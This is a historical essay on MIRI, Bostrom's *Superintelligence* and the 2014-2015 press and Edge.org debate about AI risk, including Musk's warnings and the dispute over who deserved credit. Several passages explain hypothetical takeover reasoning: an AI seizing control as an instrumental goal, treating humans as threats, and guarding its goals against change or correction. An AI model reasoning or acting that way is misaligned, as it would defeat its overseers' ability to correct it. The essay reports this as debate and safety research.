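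Grace also quoted outside critics. The final post, *Superintelligence 29* (Grace, 2015), included a long extract from an interview with Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars: the problem might be hundreds of years away, and he could not see how to work on it productively. One reader found this fairly reasonable for technical work, but objected that although overpopulation on Mars would be obvious when it came, people might not recognize when technical work on AI safety became possible, and that point might come too late.

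### The end of the group and the missing guide

The final post appeared on 30 March 2015, after 29 weeks, and drew 27 comments. Grace listed six organisations working on AI risk, including MIRI, and said that she was involved with two of them. One member reported giving part of their income to MIRI but did not attribute this to the book or the group. Another had not contributed to the discussions but had found the summaries and opposing views useful. Someone also asked for a good short summary of the case for caring about AI risk, and another person replied that they were surprised there wasn't one.

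The final reading guide might have helped, but MIRI seems never to have published it. In March 2015 MIRI still planned to compile it after the group finished. Grace did not mention this plan in her last post, although she joked about a "mysterious 30th section" in the preliminary guide that the group had not covered. She added an index of the weekly posts to her original announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*, but no link to a finished guide. MIRI's page of her blog posts has only the announcement of the group. A guide could have come out somewhere else.

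MIRI may not have seen the reading group mainly as outreach. Muehlhauser's list of outreach for 2014 included the Berkeley talk but not the reading group, which he mentioned among unfinished strategy research. By then he was supporting new strategy work only when donors had funded it specifically, and the guide would have competed with technical research for staff time. Grace's 29 posts, which contain the notes MIRI had meant to turn into the guide, are still on LessWrong.

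## Musk's remarks, the press coverage and MIRI's replies, August to December 2014

Six weeks before the reading group opened, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter. He warned about AI several more times over the next four months, and journalists usually mentioned the book when they reported his warnings. MIRI did little to start this coverage, but it tried to correct critics' misreadings of Bostrom's argument.

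### Musk and the book

On the weekend of 2–3 August 2014, Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but said it was increasingly probable that they were. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.) On Monday, ABC News reported in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) that Musk had commented after reading the book, whose American release was still four weeks away.

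Musk was worried about AI before *Superintelligence* came out. On 17 June he told the business channel CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, to keep an eye on the technology and not to make money (Weiss 2014, *Elon Musk*). He mentioned the *Terminator* films. When the interviewers asked what anyone could do about the danger, he said he didn't know. They suggested escaping to Mars, and he said the AI would soon follow.

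Musk had talked to Bostrom by then, since Bostrom thanked him in the acknowledgements. The book therefore did not create Musk's concern, but it may have sharpened it. In October, Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, reported a warning about a much more ordinary machine than the Terminator. Bostrom used similar examples of programs that do terrible harm while carrying out ordinary tasks, but he was not the only one. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, had described an anti-virus program that stops infected emails by killing everyone who might send one.

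No direct link between MIRI and Musk's reading of the book is known, but there are several indirect ones:

- Jaan Tallinn, whom Open Philanthropy described as a major MIRI donor, went on to co-found both CSER and FLI. Musk joined CSER's advisory board in 2014.
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had received a MIRI grant for some of his early work.
- Musk also recommended James Barrat's book on AI risk, for which MIRI had held a launch party.

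Musk knew people who knew MIRI, but that doesn't show that anyone at MIRI told him about the book. His conversations with Bostrom are a simpler explanation of how he learned of it.

The tweets brought MIRI some publicity, not all of it welcome. In *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, Pasick explained the danger partly with a well-known line from Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, that an AI would neither love nor hate you, but could use your atoms for something else. He then described Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes everyone who failed to help create it. Yudkowsky had deleted discussion of it from LessWrong, and Pasick reprinted his angry reply, in capital letters, to the person who had raised it.

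### The coverage in October and November

Musk made his best-known remark in late October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes the passage in full. Musk guessed that AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulation, perhaps international. He compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", as in stories where a man is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. He did not mention Bostrom or MIRI in this passage, but reporters made the connection. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* traced Musk's fear through the August tweets to the June interview. It also quoted the investor Roger McNamee, who thought AI was an irrelevant worry compared with government surveillance, needless wars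 and pollution.

The *Financial Times*, which had already put *Superintelligence* at the top of its summer science reading list, ran a story by Richard Waters on 31 October that featured MIRI. On MIRI's blog, Muehlhauser called it a good piece, told people to read it, and added a few clarifications. He described it as a story "on MIRI and others". FLI also recommended it, but in *November 2014 Newsletter*, Galef (2014) told subscribers that it was about "organizations like FLI", without mentioning MIRI.

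LessWrong members discussed the story in *A Story on MIRI in the Financial Times*. One thought MIRI's profile and competence were both rising. Another expected the references to vanish once the excitement about self-driving cars, walking robots and language software faded, as earlier waves of excitement had. Two weeks later, Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas, hosted a long discussion devoted to the subject.

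The discussion began on 14 November with *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, wanted to talk about news reports of warnings by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Edge's editor, John Brockman, cited a report from June, before *Superintelligence* was published. He credited Bostrom with informing the conversation "in part".

Lanier objected to treating AI as a new kind of creature. He pointed out that translation software matches new text with examples from millions of human translators. Companies collect new examples every day without paying for them, he said, and the idea of an intelligent machine helps to hide the people who did the work. He also argued that if someone invented a cheap drone that anyone could print at home and use to kill, it would be just as deadly whether a teenager, a terrorist or a program directed it. He concluded that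 society should worry about the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and that talk of dangerous AI was a distraction.

This works for a weapon that people already know about, but less well for a system able to invent its own weapons or persuade people to act for it, because nobody could list that system's actuators in advance. Muehlhauser made a similar point in a footnote to his reply to Edge, where he compared Lanier's claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators, not their intelligence.

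For a short time the Edge page also had a comment from Musk. He wrote that progress in general AI was close to exponential, and that "something seriously dangerous" might happen within five years, or ten at most. According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, he had meant the message to be private and Edge published it through a misunderstanding. People copied the comment before it disappeared, and the *Daily Mail* reported that robots could kill everyone in five years. In the LessWrong thread *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one member with a technical background in AI argued that seeing demonstrations and talking to chief executives did not make Musk an expert. Another reported that the comedian Stephen Colbert had made fun of Musk's warnings on television, and thought this had greatly increased the number of people who had heard of AI risk. Musk's ten-year limit passed in November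 2024, but the prediction is hard to judge because he had not said what would count as seriously dangerous. He expected trouble much sooner than MIRI did.

Hawking's warnings also began before the book. In the spring of 2014 he wrote an article with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek, arguing that people were too complacent about superintelligent machines. In December he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The philosopher Luciano Floridi later replied in a *Financial Times* article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. He agreed that it could, and added that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse could too. Hawking's sentence was easy to mock because it gave his conclusion without the reasoning.

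### MIRI's reply to the Edge discussion

Muehlhauser replied to Edge on 18 November in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*. He thought several contributors had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*, and that some might be answering arguments they had heard from other people.

The physicist Lee Smolin had complained that people who worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Muehlhauser answered that neither Bostrom nor MIRI argued this way. Some kinds of hardware and software had improved exponentially and others had not, and for most parts of AI nobody had a good measure of progress to extrapolate from. MIRI's estimates of when human-level AI would arrive therefore covered a very wide range and drew on many separate considerations.

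This clears Bostrom of Smolin's charge, since most of the book is about what would happen after a breakthrough, whenever it came. But Smolin had not invented the argument, because Musk, the book's most famous reader, had just written on the same page that progress was nearly exponential and the danger was close. MIRI was benefiting from Musk's publicity but did not share his forecast, and Muehlhauser did not mention that forecast when he corrected Smolin.

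The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why an intelligent machine would want to take over the world. He thought people who feared this were projecting the psychology of a domineering male onto machines. He attributed human aggression to natural selection and said that being intelligent is not the same as wanting something. Muehlhauser welcomed this as agreement with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals are independent. He then argued that a machine could have reason to take over the world without wanting power for its own sake, because doing so would help it achieve almost any goal. He applied this argument to Bostrom's pi program, which would also treat humans as a possible threat to its work.

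Pinker had asked for a motive, and this supplies one unrelated to male psychology. But Muehlhauser left out Bostrom's qualification about agents with serious rivals. Someone who agrees with Pinker could also ask why engineers would build a powerful machine with a goal it can never finish, or why the machine would not understand that they meant something else. Muehlhauser raised both questions himself, in brackets, but referred readers to chapter 8 of the book instead of answering them.

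Stuart Russell's contribution to Edge, which Muehlhauser recommended in an update, deals with this better. Russell imagined a system that controls *n* variables but whose objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system loses nothing by changing the others, so it will push them to extremes if that improves its objective even slightly. Suppose a program runs a city's traffic and its objective includes travel times but not air quality. It will allow any amount of pollution to save drivers a second. This can happen with an ordinary goal, without the program wanting power or misunderstanding anyone. The engineers only have to leave out something that people care about, which is easy to do. Russell's argument does not show that the result would be a catastrophe, because that depends on how much the system controls.

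The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubted the usual story in which an AI reprograms itself so that outsiders can't alter it, and could not see what the AI would gain. Muehlhauser replied that the AI would be more likely to achieve its present goals if no one could replace them. Bostrom lists protecting one's goals as a convergent instrumental goal. In a footnote, Muehlhauser made an exception for an AI that trusted the person making the change to do it better than it could itself, but he did not expect a superhuman AI to trust humans that much.

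This gives Kelly the advantage he was looking for, but only for part of the program. An AI that improves itself has to alter much of its own code, so it would want to keep its goals fixed and leave the rest open to change. That may be difficult even for the AI. MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle was about how a system could trust a rewritten version of itself. MIRI had also released a technical report in 2014, *Corrigibility*, on designing systems that would let their makers correct them, so it did not regard resistance to correction as inevitable.

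Kelly had also written that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. Muehlhauser replied with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated software nearly bankrupted it before any human could react.

In January 2015, MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* similarly corrected the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle, and complained that the public debate had come to centre on people's feelings about the word "AI". Not every misunderstanding came from headlines, since Searle had read the book.

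### MIRI's expected dates, then and now

In his reply to Smolin, Muehlhauser cited a survey of the most-cited living AI researchers, whose median answers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. He wrote that he and Bostrom would put more of the probability on later years. MIRI wanted work to start at once because it thought the safety problem was extremely hard, harder than managing climate change, and would need several decades of preparation. Thousands of able people were already working on climate change and only a handful on AI safety, so Muehlhauser thought more of the best minds should go into AI safety and fewer into climate change.

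Much of this depends on the problem's difficulty, which Muehlhauser asserted without giving reasons. The survey was weak evidence for any date. Brooks had pointed to a MIRI report on 95 earlier predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than other people. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the report, replied that this was a reason to doubt confident forecasts in either direction, including Brooks's view that human-level AI was too far off to worry about.

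MIRI has since become much more pessimistic about the time available. If Soares is right that humanity probably has less than ten years left, there is no time for the decades of preparation Muehlhauser wanted. MIRI has also lost hope of a thorough solution. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 MIRI essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he would settle for a powerful AI that did one great engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. In 2014 MIRI used its late forecasts for advanced AI to show that it was not alarmist, which it could not do today.

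### Who deserved the credit

The dispute over credit began before most of the coverage. In early October 2014, Scott Alexander described on Slate Star Codex an argument he had been having with su3su2u1, an anonymous critic with a doctorate in physics who worked in machine learning. The critic had dismissed MIRI as mainly producing blog posts and fan fiction. Alexander answered that MIRI had been very successful at outreach, citing favourable attention from Hawking, Musk, Russell and others, and the sales and good reviews of *Superintelligence*. He wrote that in about ten years the idea of an intelligence explosion had gone from crackpottery to something that public intellectuals took seriously.

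The critic accepted that the book was selling well but called this "more advertising". The critic argued that a research institute should be judged by its research, which is usually measured by how often other academics cite it. The critic counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in MIRI's whole history, and thought that most physics doctoral students published that many papers on their own in about half the time MIRI had existed. The critic also said that hardly anyone outside MIRI and FHI cited the work, and that most of the famous supporters were not AI researchers.

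Alexander replied that outreach had been one of MIRI's stated aims until about 2013, so it was fair to count it as a success. He compared *Superintelligence* to *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about global warming, which nobody would dismiss as self-promotion for Gore. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that publicity is worthless, but it does not show that MIRI produced the publicity, because Gore presented his own film, whereas Bostrom worked at Oxford and wrote his own book. Alexander admitted that giving MIRI the credit took some faith, and that the same things might have happened without it. The critic never pressed him on this, because both were mainly arguing about whether publicity mattered.

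In his review of 2014 for MIRI, Muehlhauser wrote that outreach about the institute's main concerns had "massively increased" that year, mostly because of others, and he named Bostrom, Hawking, Musk, CSER and FLI. He thought their efforts were also largely why Edge chose machines that think as the subject of its annual question for 2015, which Yudkowsky and others answered. Organisations seldom give credit away, so the review is good evidence that others were mostly responsible for the increase, although it also suited Muehlhauser to show that MIRI had been right to leave outreach to them. MIRI did slightly more than his list of outreach suggests. He counted the blog replies to the *Financial Times*, Edge and Brooks as strategic research, and he mentioned without details that MIRI had organised some media stories.

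The University of Georgia's *AI Newsletter* (2015) suggested that phones and other products had also drawn public attention to AI in 2014, because they could now understand speech, translate and recognise images.

A better case for MIRI's influence would start with Stuart Russell. He and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, devoted three pages of their AI textbook to the possibility that success in AI could end the human race, and cited Yudkowsky there. Russell later wrote the article with Hawking, introduced Bostrom at Berkeley and answered the critics on Edge. The citation shows that Russell had read Yudkowsky, but doesn't prove that Yudkowsky changed his mind. Still, it is the kind of academic attention the critic said MIRI lacked, and it came before *Superintelligence*.

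### Musk's gift

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to FLI, not MIRI, for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI, which had existed for less than a year, distributed the money through a grants programme to which Open Philanthropy also contributed. The Future of Humanity Institute and CSER were to receive £1 million between them. MIRI received $166,943 from FLI in 2015, equal to less than 2% of Musk's gift. FLI and MIRI were on good terms, and FLI introduced MIRI as a partner when it republished Bensinger (2015) in *MIRI November Newsletter*.

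In June 2014, LessWrong members had discussed Musk's CNBC interview in the thread *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*. One hoped that his interest might lead him to support MIRI, which it eventually did, indirectly and on a small scale. Another objected that his good intentions would not matter if he later invested in unsafe AI. In 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, a laboratory that, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), set out to create superintelligence with safeguards.
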